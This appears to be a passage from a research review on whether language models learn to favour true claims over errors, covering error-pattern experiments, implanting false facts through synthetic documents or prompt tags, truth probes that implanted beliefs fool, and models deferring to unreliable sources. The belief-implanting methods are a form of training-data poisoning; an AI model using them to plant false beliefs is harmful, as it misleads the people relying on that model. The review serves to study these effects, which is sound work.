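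For *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov trained language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the training text, the errors were random. In another, all the errors for a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

For example, the answer to "Expand and simplify 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x" is 2x + 15. A random error might turn it into 2x + 11. A false rule that multiplies only the first term in a bracket always gives 2x + 5.

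Studies of contradictory training text usually compare the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. This comparison is misleading when errors can take many forms. Suppose half the training text gives the correct answer and the other half is split evenly among ten wrong answers, and the model cannot predict which wrong answer will appear. A model that only reproduces these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.05. The correct answer is more probable in every comparison, even though the model assigns half the total probability to errors.

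Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error generator could produce:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(wrongᵢ)]

In the example, the correct answer's share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50 per cent. A model that only copies the frequencies in its training text scores 50 per cent however many different errors the text contains, so only a higher score shows a preference for the correct answer.

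| Parameters | Random errors: correct answer beats one wrong answer | Random errors: share of the correct answer | One false rule: share of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the model favoured correct answers over random errors by 9 points. The advantage was 37 points in the one-to-one comparison. On a second set of problems, written by a different generator, the share was 59.4 per cent at the same size.

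Small models spread some of their probability over answers that never occurred in training, and the sum counts all of these as wrong, so their low shares don't mean that they favoured errors. On a related set of problems with no errors in the training text, a model with 3.5 million parameters still scored only 64.1 per cent, while one with 86 million scored 99.7 per cent.

Against a single false rule, the correct answer had no advantage at any model size. The figures fall slightly below 50 per cent mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, behaved the same way on unseen problems. The correct answer's share was 54.5 to 56.8 per cent against random errors and 49.3 to 50.7 per cent against one false rule.

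The result for consistent errors also held for ordinary prose. Krestnikov altered Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing names throughout, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal numbers of original and altered paragraphs gave the original the higher probability in only 46 to 49 per cent of new pairs.

When consistent errors outnumbered correct solutions, the model favoured the errors. The smallest model favoured the false solution in 72 per cent of pairs when 60 per cent of the training solutions used the false rule, and in 90 per cent of pairs when 80 per cent did. Random errors had much less effect. An 86-million-parameter model trained on four different random errors for every correct solution still gave the correct answer a share of 36 per cent, compared with the 20 per cent expected if it had simply matched the frequencies in its training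 text.

When the errors in its training text are scattered, a model can also give correct answers without preferring them. A model that must give one answer often picks the most probable one. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.5 and ten errors share the rest equally, each error has a probability of only 0.05, so the model picks the correct answer. This may partly explain why the 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8 per cent of test problems after training with random errors, but only 35.5 per cent after training with a false rule. The same effect supports the sceptics' point that a model can usually be right without having distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

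### Errors that a model can predict

Krestnikov originally explained the preference by compression. Correct arithmetic follows a few short rules, while random errors have to be memorised one at a time. If training favours whatever takes the least information to store, it should favour the correct answers over random errors. A single false rule is about as short as the true one, so training should favour neither. A complicated false system should be at some disadvantage, but less than random errors.

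Misleading comparisons made two experiments seem to confirm this prediction. In the first, as the number of false rules rose from one to ten, the proportion of cases in which the correct answer beat a single wrong one rose from 47 to 90 per cent, but the correct answer's share against all the wrong answers fell from 47.9 to 38.7 per cent.

The second experiment used one false rule, which added an amount from a table to the result of a multiplication. Longer tables made the rule more complicated. As the table grew from one entry to 64, the correct answer's share against the one error in the training text rose from 55.6 to 71.8 per cent in the 86-million-parameter model. Its share fell slightly, from 55.6 to 51.3 per cent, against every error the rule could have produced. The models had failed to learn the longer tables and instead spread their probability over the entries. Krestnikov has withdrawn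 the claim that more complicated errors do worse, and now treats compression as the idea that inspired the experiments rather than something they measured.

Whether the model could predict the error did matter. In a further experiment, every problem had a fixed set of possible wrong answers, about 17 on average, and the versions of the training text differed only in how the wrong answer was selected. In one version, the selection was random. In another, the last digit of a number in the problem determined the error through a table with ten entries. If the problem contains 47 × 6, which is 282, and the table assigns +3 to the digit 7, the text always gives 285, and a model can learn the pattern.

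When the choice was random, the correct answer's share was above 50 per cent in all five models, which had 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The share fell to 43 to 45 per cent when the choice followed the learnable pattern. It was 48 to 49 per cent when the choice depended on two or three digits, which made the pattern harder to learn.

A share below 50 per cent does not show that the models preferred the false system. In the 474-million-parameter model, the correct answer still held 65 per cent of the probability against the error that the pattern would select. The models may have become less confident in the correct answer and spread the lost probability over the other errors. Krestnikov cannot use the saved results to distinguish between these explanations, and the two versions of the training text also contained different problems.

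One consistent rule did do worse than the truth. Its table had a single entry, so it added the same amount to the first multiplication in every problem and left the rest of the solution correct. The correct answer's share was 55.6 per cent at 86 million parameters and 62.6 per cent at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, but the rule may have clashed with the correct steps around it. When he built checks against other types of problem into the false-rule solutions, the correct answer won 60 to 71 per cent of one-to-one comparisons, up from about half. However, he did not measure its share against all possible errors in that experiment.

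If this explanation is right, models are more likely to prefer a false claim the less it conflicts with the text around it. These models are all tiny by current standards, and mathematics is unusual because its rules are strict and its errors are easy to list. A preference of 5 to 9 points is still evidence that next-word prediction can favour correct statements without labels or differences in style, but it is not evidence of a preference for truth as such, because a well-organised falsehood can remove it.

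### Formal and well-spelled text

Krestnikov kept the style of right and wrong answers the same. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, instead gave conflicting claims different styles. They invented 1,000 people and wrote two biographies for each, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects and employers. For example, one version might appear only in newspaper style and the other only in the style of a novel ("Once upon a time, ..."). They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on both versions, then tested which one it gave the higher probability when both were stated in short, plain sentences.

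| Conflicting versions | Model favoured the first version |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% |
| Good and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media and novel | 50.2% |

Each side gave only one version of each fact, so disagreement within a side cannot have inflated these figures. Models also preferred newspapers to novels much more often for some facts than for others, choosing the newspaper version for 80 per cent of birth dates but only 55 per cent of employers.

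The test sentences were written plainly, as newspapers are, which might have favoured the newspaper version, so Li and colleagues rewrote them in the style of a novel. The newspaper version was still preferred in 64.8 per cent of cases. Pythia-6.9B favoured newspapers over social media in 77.3 per cent of cases, a stronger preference than Llama's, and the preference grew with size across the Pythia models. Two Chinese models showed similar but weaker preferences when trained on Chinese text.

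Li and colleagues suggest that models favour formal text because it usually agrees with the rest of their training text. To test this, they attributed conflicting biographies to two groups of made-up newspapers. For some of the people, further documents in a neutral style supported one group more often than the other. The model then favoured that group's newspapers even for people about whom there was no supporting evidence.

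They next tried to undo the model's preference for newspaper style. The preference disappeared when equal numbers of neutral documents supported newspapers and novels, and reversed when nine documents supported the novels for every one that supported the newspapers. The model was therefore responding to which style other text agreed with, and used formality only as a clue.

Checking could plausibly affect what a model learns from text in this way. Newspapers and journals employ people to check what they print, which is presumably one reason they agree with other sources. But the model responds to the style rather than the individual claim, so an invented study in flawless scientific prose can be favored over a careful observer's badly spelled report. The preference is modest, since models still favored the less formal version in about four cases out of ten. Li and colleagues also worked only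 with synthetic biographies, and they fine-tuned existing models, so they did not show that agreement between sources produced the preference during the original training.

### Implanting a false fact

The biographies in the earlier experiments did not contradict anything the models already knew. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when training text does contradict something a model has learned. Its main method, synthetic document finetuning, starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which a false claim is true. Another model then writes about 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers mix these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and train the target model, usually the chat model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, to predict the text.

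Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They compared the method with stating the false fact persuasively in the model's prompt and with mechanistic editing, which directly changes the parts of the model that link a subject to a fact about it.

A model might repeat a sentence it has seen thousands of times without using it for anything else. The researchers therefore measured "belief depth": how widely the model applies the false fact, whether it sticks to that fact when challenged, and whether its activations resemble those for true statements.

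They tested how widely the model applied a fact by setting tasks that depended on it without mentioning it. For the cake example, they asked for smart oven code, safety procedures for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models trained on the documents generally used the false fact in all three kinds of task, as did prompted models, but mechanistically edited models mostly did not.

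The researchers challenged the models by telling them that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, by asking them to find the errors in a text containing the false fact, and by having a second model argue against them for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the false fact, but models trained on documents mostly kept to it unless it contradicted basic knowledge. Letting a reasoning model (one that writes out its thinking before it answers) think for longer made almost no difference, and it changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases.

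The results for the least plausible facts were less consistent. A model trained on documents claiming that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square, used the false law to solve physics problems. But it could identify the error when asked to criticise a text that stated the same law.

Models learned a false fact more readily if they already assigned the false answer a higher probability before training. That probability explained roughly 60 per cent of the variation between facts on most measures. Models usually began to learn the false fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. Larger models learned the false facts at least as readily as smaller ones, so greater general knowledge did not make them more resistant.

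### What probes detect in implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on general-knowledge questions, using activations from layer 35 of the 70B model. They then tested it on pairs of answers, one with the implanted false fact and one with the real fact. They counted the implant as successful only if the probe scored the false answer as true and the true answer as false. This happened most of the time for all but the most egregious falsehoods.

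A persuasive prompt had a similar effect on the probe, although prompted models often abandoned the false fact when challenged. The probe therefore responds to what the model is currently treating as true, which may be less firmly held than ordinary knowledge. (Later experiments with different speakers and contexts look at this possibility more closely.)

The researchers also looked for any direction that could still separate implanted falsehoods from genuine facts. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one. They call the probe adversarial because its training data includes labelled implanted falsehoods, which train it to find whatever still distinguishes them. They included the implanted true facts to stop the probe from simply detecting synthetic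 documents.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Ordinary probe | Adversarial probe | Disclaimers in the training documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually fooled | Missed all | Little or no effect |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually fooled | Missed three of five | Little or no effect |
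| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually fooled | Mostly detected | Little or no effect |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Fooled less often | Mostly detected | Weaker belief |

Slocum and colleagues warn against concluding from the adversarial probe's success that the model still distinguishes the false facts from true ones. They found that the probe relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seems. Their invented documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, probably because the false facts were surprising to the model that wrote them. The probe may have detected this difference in wording.

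The ordinary probe is closer to what most studies of truth directions use, and its errors show that a truth signal can change with the training text even when the facts do not. But the egregious cases resisted implanting, which also matters for the sceptics' claim. If a model simply adopted whatever it had read most recently, the inverse cube law should have been as easy to implant as a false news item. Decades of physics text in the original training data apparently made it harder.

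### Disclaimers and pretence

Slocum and colleagues tested whether explicit warnings weaken a model's belief in false claims from its training documents. Such warnings should have a strong effect if the model can use a document's wording to judge how much to trust it. The researchers added a notice to the top of every invented document, stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also listed the parts that were untrue. Both notices weakened belief in egregious falsehoods but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones, even though the model easily recognised such documents as untrustworthy when asked about them.

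How authoritative the sources seemed also made little difference. The researchers rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none, and models learned the false fact equally well each time. Replacing technical language with everyday words reduced belief somewhat on some tests. Stating the false fact clearly, without contradictions between documents, mattered more.

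Differences in the training text may explain why this seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that style affects which version a model favours. Their model read two conflicting versions during the same training, so even a weak clue could lead it to favour one. Slocum and colleagues' documents all supported the same false claim. A clue about reliability may affect which of two closely matched versions a model favours without stopping it from learning a claim that nothing else in the new training text contradicts.

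One kind of warning that did work was an instruction to pretend that a list of false facts was true. The researchers trained a model on conversations that began with this instruction. When they later removed it, the model no longer accepted the false facts. They suggest that training had changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. At the top of documents, such an instruction was less effective than in conversations but more effective than a plain disclaimer.

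These results weaken the argument that traces of checking in text will lead a model to sort claims by whether they were checked. A model may be able to recognise that a page is unreliable and still learn its contents, because the training objective rewards it for predicting the page either way. However, the experiment is a harsh test, because every document about the false fact carried the same warning, and using that warning would not have improved the model's predictions of the new training text. Training pushes a model more strongly to use a mark of reliability when the mark helps to predict other text, as it did with the made-up newspapers.

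### False facts placed in the prompt

Teaching a model false facts by training it on documents requires a separate run for each fact. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to accept any fact put in a special tag in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B, a chat model, on documents about up to 10,000 false facts. Each document followed a prompt that stated its fact inside the tag, and the model learned to predict the document but not the tag. They then put new false facts in the tag, for example that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and asked the model to plan a trip to Canada's capital.

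An answer counted as a success only if it relied on the false fact and never cited the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the success rate was 9 per cent for the original model, 65 per cent after training on 100 facts, and 86 per cent after 10,000. The model's answers also included made-up supporting details and claims that the real facts were out of date.

Sutradhar and Roger used a "Jacobian lens", which translates activations from the model's middle layers into words, and measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" came up. In the original model, a false fact in the tag brought up many more of these words than no fact did. In the trained model, it brought up about as few as a true fact did. A model trained on documents about one false fact showed the same pattern for that fact but still registered other false facts as false.

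When a user pushed back twice, the effect was weaker than that of training on a single fact, especially for egregious facts and for events after the model's training data ends. For the later events, the model also tended to cite the prompt as its source. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts. Results on false facts from two public collections followed a similar trend but were lower. Sutradhar and Roger also point out that answers alone don't show whether a model believes a fact or is going along with its instructions. The Jacobian lens only partly solves this problem, because a model could represent its doubts in ways that counting a few words would miss.

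Their method did less damage to a model's ability to tell real things from invented ones. They asked models whether various things, including Hogwarts and an invented river called the Ondari, were real or fictional. Models trained on documents about one false fact had largely lost this ability, while the model trained to use the tag kept most of it. Learning one falsehood from thousands of documents can therefore affect how a model treats unrelated claims.

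The training in effect taught Qwen the convention that whatever is in the tag is true. Ordinary text has similar conventions, such as presenting encyclopedia entries as fact and short stories as fiction. The experiment suggests that a model can learn to treat an unfamiliar statement as true because of where it appears, even if it conflicts with what the model has memorized. This would be useful if the tag marked checked claims, but here it marked thousands of false ones, and the model learned the convention just as well.

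### One truth direction, four descriptions of the world

A probe trained after a model has learned a falsehood may detect something that the new training created. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, avoided this problem by finding the truth direction first. They then trained copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of invented documents about people who use AI assistants. Each set had 12,358 documents, and all four shared the same tasks and genres but differed in why people mainly used the assistants: to help others, to exploit others, to advance themselves by fair means, or simply to finish a task.

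The researchers found the truth direction with Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler's method, which separates truth from the effect of "not". They used the original model's activations for statements about cities and translations of Spanish words, along with their negations. They then applied the direction, unchanged, to the four newly trained models. In each model, the activations for its own description of users lay further towards "true" than those for the other three descriptions. This also held when the researchers negated the claims.

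At most one of the four descriptions of what most users want can be right. A direction fitted to facts about geography and vocabulary therefore classified incompatible claims as true, depending on each model's training documents. The documents shared a task and genre, so differences in topic are unlikely to explain this result.

The new beliefs also affected what the models did. In a game where a player can send money to a partner who may return some of it, models trained on descriptions of exploitative users expected less back than models trained on descriptions of helpful ones. When the partner had a long record of exploiting others, they sent an average of $0.08 out of $10 to a person but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. They had learned something about people and were not just repeating sentences from the documents.

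The models' stated beliefs shifted even when documents about exploitative users made up only 1 per cent of the training tokens. But models have little firm knowledge of users' motives, and Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that changing a model's belief about the capital of France would take far more text.

### Shared errors and scattered ones

Checking claims tends to make them agree with each other. Suppose ten web pages give the population of a town. Five use the census figure, 41,200, and the other five each give a different guess. A model that reproduces the frequencies in its training text gives the census figure a probability of 0.5 and each guess 0.1. If it also discounts unpredictable errors, as Krestnikov's largest models did, the census figure gets a little more than 0.5. The model then favours the checked figure even though nothing labels it as checked, and even if the pages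 don't mention the census.

If the other five authors all copied a blogger who guessed 60,000, the model would have no basis for favoring either figure unless the surrounding text distinguished them. A sixth copy would put the guess ahead. People who measure the same thing usually get similar results because the thing itself limits what they can find, but people also agree when they copy one another, even if nobody measured anything.

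The four reports about the pot of water fit the same pattern. If many people guess how full it is, as Ben did, their answers will vary and a model can discount them. Dev's rumour becomes harder to discount each time somebody repeats it. Carla's stuck gauge gives everyone the same wrong reading, so a hundred people who reported it honestly would seem to confirm one another. Anna's single look under the lid appears only once in the text, so it has no repetition to support it.

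A model's other knowledge gives some further protection against falsehoods, because a falsehood that conflicts with a lot of other text is harder to implant and easier for a probe to detect. But this also protects whatever most of the text agrees on, including old mistakes. The common but mistaken belief that a day on Mercury is shorter than its year is likely to be easy to implant and hard to detect, because people who have it wrong all give the same answer, and that answer conflicts with very little else that most of them write.

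## Whether models learn more from sources that proved reliable

A model that learns from text cannot check the pot of water, but it could learn that Anna's earlier reports agreed with what other people wrote and that Dev's did not. If it then learned more from Anna's next report than from Dev's, it would be separating checked claims from unchecked ones by their source. Looking for this difference tests the sceptics' claim more directly than a truth probe does. The truth signals that probes find seem to depend mostly on facts the model has memorised, whereas a source's record could also help with a measurement or rumour that is new to the model.

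Training models to predict the next word gives some reason to expect them to learn more from sources that proved reliable. Storing a source's statements lowers the training penalty on other documents if the statements usually help to predict them, and raises it if they usually mislead. Researchers have tested whether models learn this difference and apply it to new statements from the same source.

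### Two tags and a set of aliases

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024), which first circulated in 2023, reports the main experiment. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open base model, on questions about 4,000 famous people, but replaced most of the names with random strings called aliases. Short documents called definitions linked each alias to a person. Each definition started with one of two tags, which represented two sources. The tags were also random strings, so the model's earlier training gave it no basis for favouring either.

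The training has two stages, with different aliases in each:

| Stage | Tag | Definition | Answers in the training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable | xyz is Cleopatra | "What did xyz do?" Queen |
| 1 | Unreliable | abc is Socrates | "Where did abc live?" United Kingdom |
| 2 | Reliable | bgn is Darwin | None |
| 2 | Unreliable | qwe is Curie | None |

In the first stage, the definition of xyz and the questions about xyz are separate documents. Pythia has already learned that Cleopatra was a queen, so storing the definition helps it predict the answer "Queen". Storing the definition of abc makes the answer "United Kingdom" harder to predict, because Socrates did not live there. Across many such aliases, the tag on a definition, reliable or unreliable, always correctly indicates whether the definition agrees with the answers.

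The second stage contains only definitions, and the model gains nothing by treating their tags differently. Its training penalty was nearly identical for both tags. The researchers then asked it questions such as "What did qwe do?" and counted how often its answers fitted the person named in the definition. A model that had learned the definition of qwe would answer "Scientist", because Curie was one.

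The model's answers matched the definition more often when the definition had the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated the experiment 20 times with new random strings. They call the effect implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it is implicit here because ordinary next-word training alone produced it.

### The size and limits of the effect

Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the effect as "small but significant". It became noticeable in Pythia models with about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size, perhaps because larger models know more of the facts needed to tell which definitions fit the answers. It also appeared in models from other families, including LLaMA2-7B. A much smaller model, trained from scratch on puzzles about lists of numbers, showed a weak form of the effect, so the effect does not require earlier training on ordinary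 language.

The model may have learned to give less weight to the unreliable source rather than more to the reliable one. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly for the name behind an alias, the gap between the two tags was wider than on the other questions, but the model did better on definitions with a third tag, which it had never seen, than on those with the reliable tag. They could not explain this result, and it did not recur when they merged the two stages into one.

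They also varied how often the first-stage answers confirmed each tag's definitions. When both tags were right half the time, the model ignored them. When the reliable tag was right for 95 per cent of its aliases and the unreliable one for 5 per cent, the tag mattered more than the evidence about the individual alias. The model learned more from the reliable tag's few wrong definitions than from the unreliable tag's few right ones. A source's good record can therefore lead a model to learn a claim that other text contradicts, whether or not the claim is true.

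The model did not appear to look up the source when it answered. In the standard word order, with the tag before the alias, a linear probe could not identify from the model's activations which tag had introduced an alias, though it could when the alias came first. In that standard order, the source had influenced how well the model learned the claim without leaving a detectable record of where the claim came from. A model could therefore learn more from careful sources and still be unable to sort its stored facts by source.

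One possible explanation is that learning a definition with the reliable tag improves the matching answers as a side effect. After the first stage, such a definition changed the model's weights in a direction more similar to the change produced by those answers. The researchers think this is part of the mechanism but do not know what causes the similarity.

### Two news sources that disagree

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, used sources that contradict each other. Their training text described 60 invented chatbots, with descriptions attributed to "TechNews" or "BusinessNews". For example, TechNews might report that a chatbot answers in German while BusinessNews gives it a different task. For 40 of the chatbots, the text also contained descriptions without a source, which agreed with one of the two. The researchers fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter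 base version of GPT-3 on this text and asked it what the other 20 chatbots did.

| TechNews right | BusinessNews right | Model's answer matched TechNews |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 98% |
| 90% | 10% | 100% |
| 75% | 25% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |

The model had no independent evidence about those 20 chatbots, so it must have carried over what it had learned about the sources. When TechNews was right 75 per cent of the time, the model followed it in 92 per cent of cases, as one would expect from a system that gives only its most probable answer. The 60 per cent in the last row should be close to 50. The difference may be chance, since the result varied by about 7 points between the five training runs.

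The experiment tested only whether the model could recall a description. When Berglund and colleagues tried to make the model behave the way the more reliable source had described, the early results were inconclusive. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets this experiment and the one with tags as a kind of inference to the best explanation, in which the model treats the source's reliability as a hypothesis that would account for the training text.

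Both experiments clearly marked the source of every claim, and the rest of the text consistently confirmed or contradicted each source. Slocum and colleagues' disclaimers, which had little effect on most implanted facts, lacked this consistent confirmation or contradiction. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that they used only toy data and that the effect still has to be reproduced with the kind of text real models train on.

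### Web addresses in the training text

A web page's address is a natural mark of its origin. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested how useful such a mark is with artificial biographies. One eighth of the training text described a limited set of people, each of whom the model saw 100 times. The rest was "junk" biographies of people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared. They then measured how much information about the first group the model could store per parameter.

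The junk cut this capacity by up to a factor of 20 compared with training on the useful biographies alone. Adding one special token to the start of every useful biography, as one might add "wikipedia.org" to every Wikipedia paragraph, reduced the loss to a factor of two. With the token and 300 encounters instead of 100, the loss disappeared. Since nobody told the model what the token meant, Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models can detect which domains are rich in knowledge and learn more from them.

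However, the "useful" biographies in this experiment were simply the ones repeated often. They were no more accurate than the junk, since both groups were invented in the same way. When the researchers instead filled the other seven eighths with endless variations on 1,000 biographies, the loss disappeared even without a token. The experiment is good evidence that marking where text comes from can steer what a model learns, but it did not test whether the model would steer its learning towards checked claims.

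Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) later applied the idea to real web text in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They put the web domain before each document for the first 90 per cent of training and left it out for the last 10. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way averaged 56.7 per cent on ten tests, compared with 55.7 per cent for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text. It matched the average of an ordinary model trained on 50 per cent more text. They did only one training run for each setting.

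Replacing every address with a random string gave the same average, 56.7 per cent. The model therefore did not need Wikipedia's name, only a marker of which documents came from the same place. This resembles the experiment with random tags. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or may only organise the text better without learning anything about the quality of each group. Short topic labels such as "technology leader biography" worked almost as well, at 56.6 per cent. This result favours the second explanation, because a topic label reveals little about who checked what.

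The effect of labels also depends on how detailed they are. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that a model trained with fine-grained labels needed 60 billion tokens to match the performance that ordinary training reached with 100 billion, while coarse labels made no noticeable difference. In experiments with artificial grammars, however, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that training with labels made models worse at inferring hidden properties of a text from a short passage. A model that usually sees no web address has to make this kind of inference to work out what sort of source it is reading.

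### Learning from a source and reading one

The sceptics' claim is about how models learn from sources. Training changes a model's weights, so what a source says can affect later answers in which the source does not appear. Most of the work from 2026 instead tests how models read sources, with the claim and the source's name both in the prompt and the weights unchanged. It also uses chat models, whose further training may have taught them to follow suggestions. This work can still show whether models have picked up any knowledge of reliability and whether they use it.

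Language models do prefer some sources to others. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of articles that had the same content but were attributed to different outlets or journals. The larger models had strong and often sensible preferences, which were similar across models. One model chose research papers attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 per cent of the time when the subject was health, but 19 per cent when it was computer vision. Other preferences made less sense. For example, some models favoured news sources with fewer followers. Telling models to ignore the source had little effect.

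A model can know which sources are reliable without learning or updating accordingly. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers. They then told each model that a named news outlet had given a figure, often a wrong one, and measured how far the model's answer moved. The 132 outlets were real, and their reliability ratings were combined from several expert sources.

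The size of the change correlated only 0.03 with the outlet's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. When a more reliable and a less reliable outlet made the same claim, models changed their answers more for the more reliable one 51 or 52 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Larger and newer models were better at accepting figures that improved their answers, but no better at weighing the source. Several newer generations have since replaced GPT-5, the newest model tested.

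Models asked to rate each outlet before updating their answers gave ratings that correlated at 0.41 with the experts' ratings, so they had some information about reliability. The changes in their answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings but only 0.09 with the experts'. Models therefore both rate sources inaccurately and fail to apply their own ratings fully. *The SMeL Test* (2025) describes a similar failure in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which identified a fan-fiction site as a non-factual source early in its reasoning but gradually stopped taking this into account.

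Models respond more clearly to broad types of source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables with conflicting facts about an invented person, place or organisation. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. The sources were also invented, so the models could not have memorised their track records. The order plausibly reflects how much checking each type of source does.

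Repetition reversed the models' ranking of sources. When the table from a social media account appeared twice, all 13 models preferred its version to the government's, although the second copy came from the same account and added no evidence. Repeating the table shifted the models' preferences by an average of 30 percentage points. Naming two social media accounts above a single table, which does add a second source, shifted them by only about 6 points. The models responded mainly to the repeated text and much less to the number of sources.

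### Advice from sources declared to be wrong

A prompt can also state how often a source is right, which removes any need to know its record. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, used this to compare models with an ideal reasoner. They asked questions with four options and added that a predictor had chosen option X. Suppose the predictor is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. It names X with probability r if X is correct, and with probability (1 − r)/3 if X is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the odds on X should therefore be multiplied by

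3r / (1 − r)

At 25 per cent accuracy, this factor is 1, and the advice should have no effect. At 5 per cent, it is about 0.16, so a model that had given X a probability of 40 per cent should lower it to about 10 per cent. At 0 per cent, the factor is zero, and the model should rule X out.

Instead, both models in this test moved towards X at every stated accuracy, including 0 per cent. Raising the stated accuracy from 5 to 95 per cent should have increased the shift in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) by 5.89, but it increased the shift by 1.46 in a small Qwen model and 0.40 in a small Gemma model. Both models moved away from X when a professor said that the answer was "not (X)", so they could use explicit negative advice. But they did not infer that X was wrong when a source that is always wrong said the answer was X.

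Advice from a "malicious actor trying to mislead you" still shifted the log-odds towards X by an average of 0.44, which would raise a probability of 40 per cent to about 51 per cent. The same advice from "my dog" shifted them by at least 2, which would raise 40 per cent to at least 83 per cent. Guo and colleagues tested only models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, because they needed hundreds of answers to each question.

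Results for larger models are more mixed. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, found questions that a model answered correctly, then told it that a source had chosen a particular wrong option. The table shows how often the model switched to that option.

| Model | Source said to be right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
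| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Claude and Gemma gave much more weight to the source with the best stated record. GPT-5.4 mostly kept its answers whatever the source's stated record, and Qwen3 followed the source about equally often at all three levels. The models had to answer without reasoning first. The study also did not measure how often they would have switched to the same option with no source mentioned, so the smallest figures may be noise. Across the four models, answers switched in 41.1 per cent of cases when the source was a "subject expert" and in 12.5 per cent when it was "most people who saw this question".

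*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) also found that models followed false claims more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. Models may do better when they can see the source's actual record. According to *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), work by Zhou and colleagues shows that models can adjust their trust in other agents based on a history of their interactions. Overall, many models can use evidence about a source when that evidence is in their context, but they do so unevenly and often give a suggestion too much weight just because somebody made it.

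### Useful for prediction but never checked

Even a model that learned perfectly from sources with good records would be sorting them by how well they predict other text. To a text learner, the answers that confirmed or contradicted Krasheninnikov and colleagues' definitions were more text, not a view of the world. Had the answers agreed with the other tag, the model would presumably have learned to favour that one. Usefulness for prediction and checking often go together, but either can occur without the other:

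| | Helps to predict other text | Does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | A census figure that hundreds of pages quote | A careful measurement in a notebook that nobody cites |
| Unchecked | A popular myth that hundreds of sites copy | A private guess that nobody repeats |

Suppose 900 web pages repeat the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, having copied it from one another, and 100 pages correct it. Storing the myth helps a model predict nine out of ten pages on the subject. Judged only by agreement with the other pages, a site that repeats the myth would seem much more reliable than an astronaut who looked for the wall and could not see it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly warn that conspiracy theories and "common misunderstandings" could provide support that merely seems consistent.

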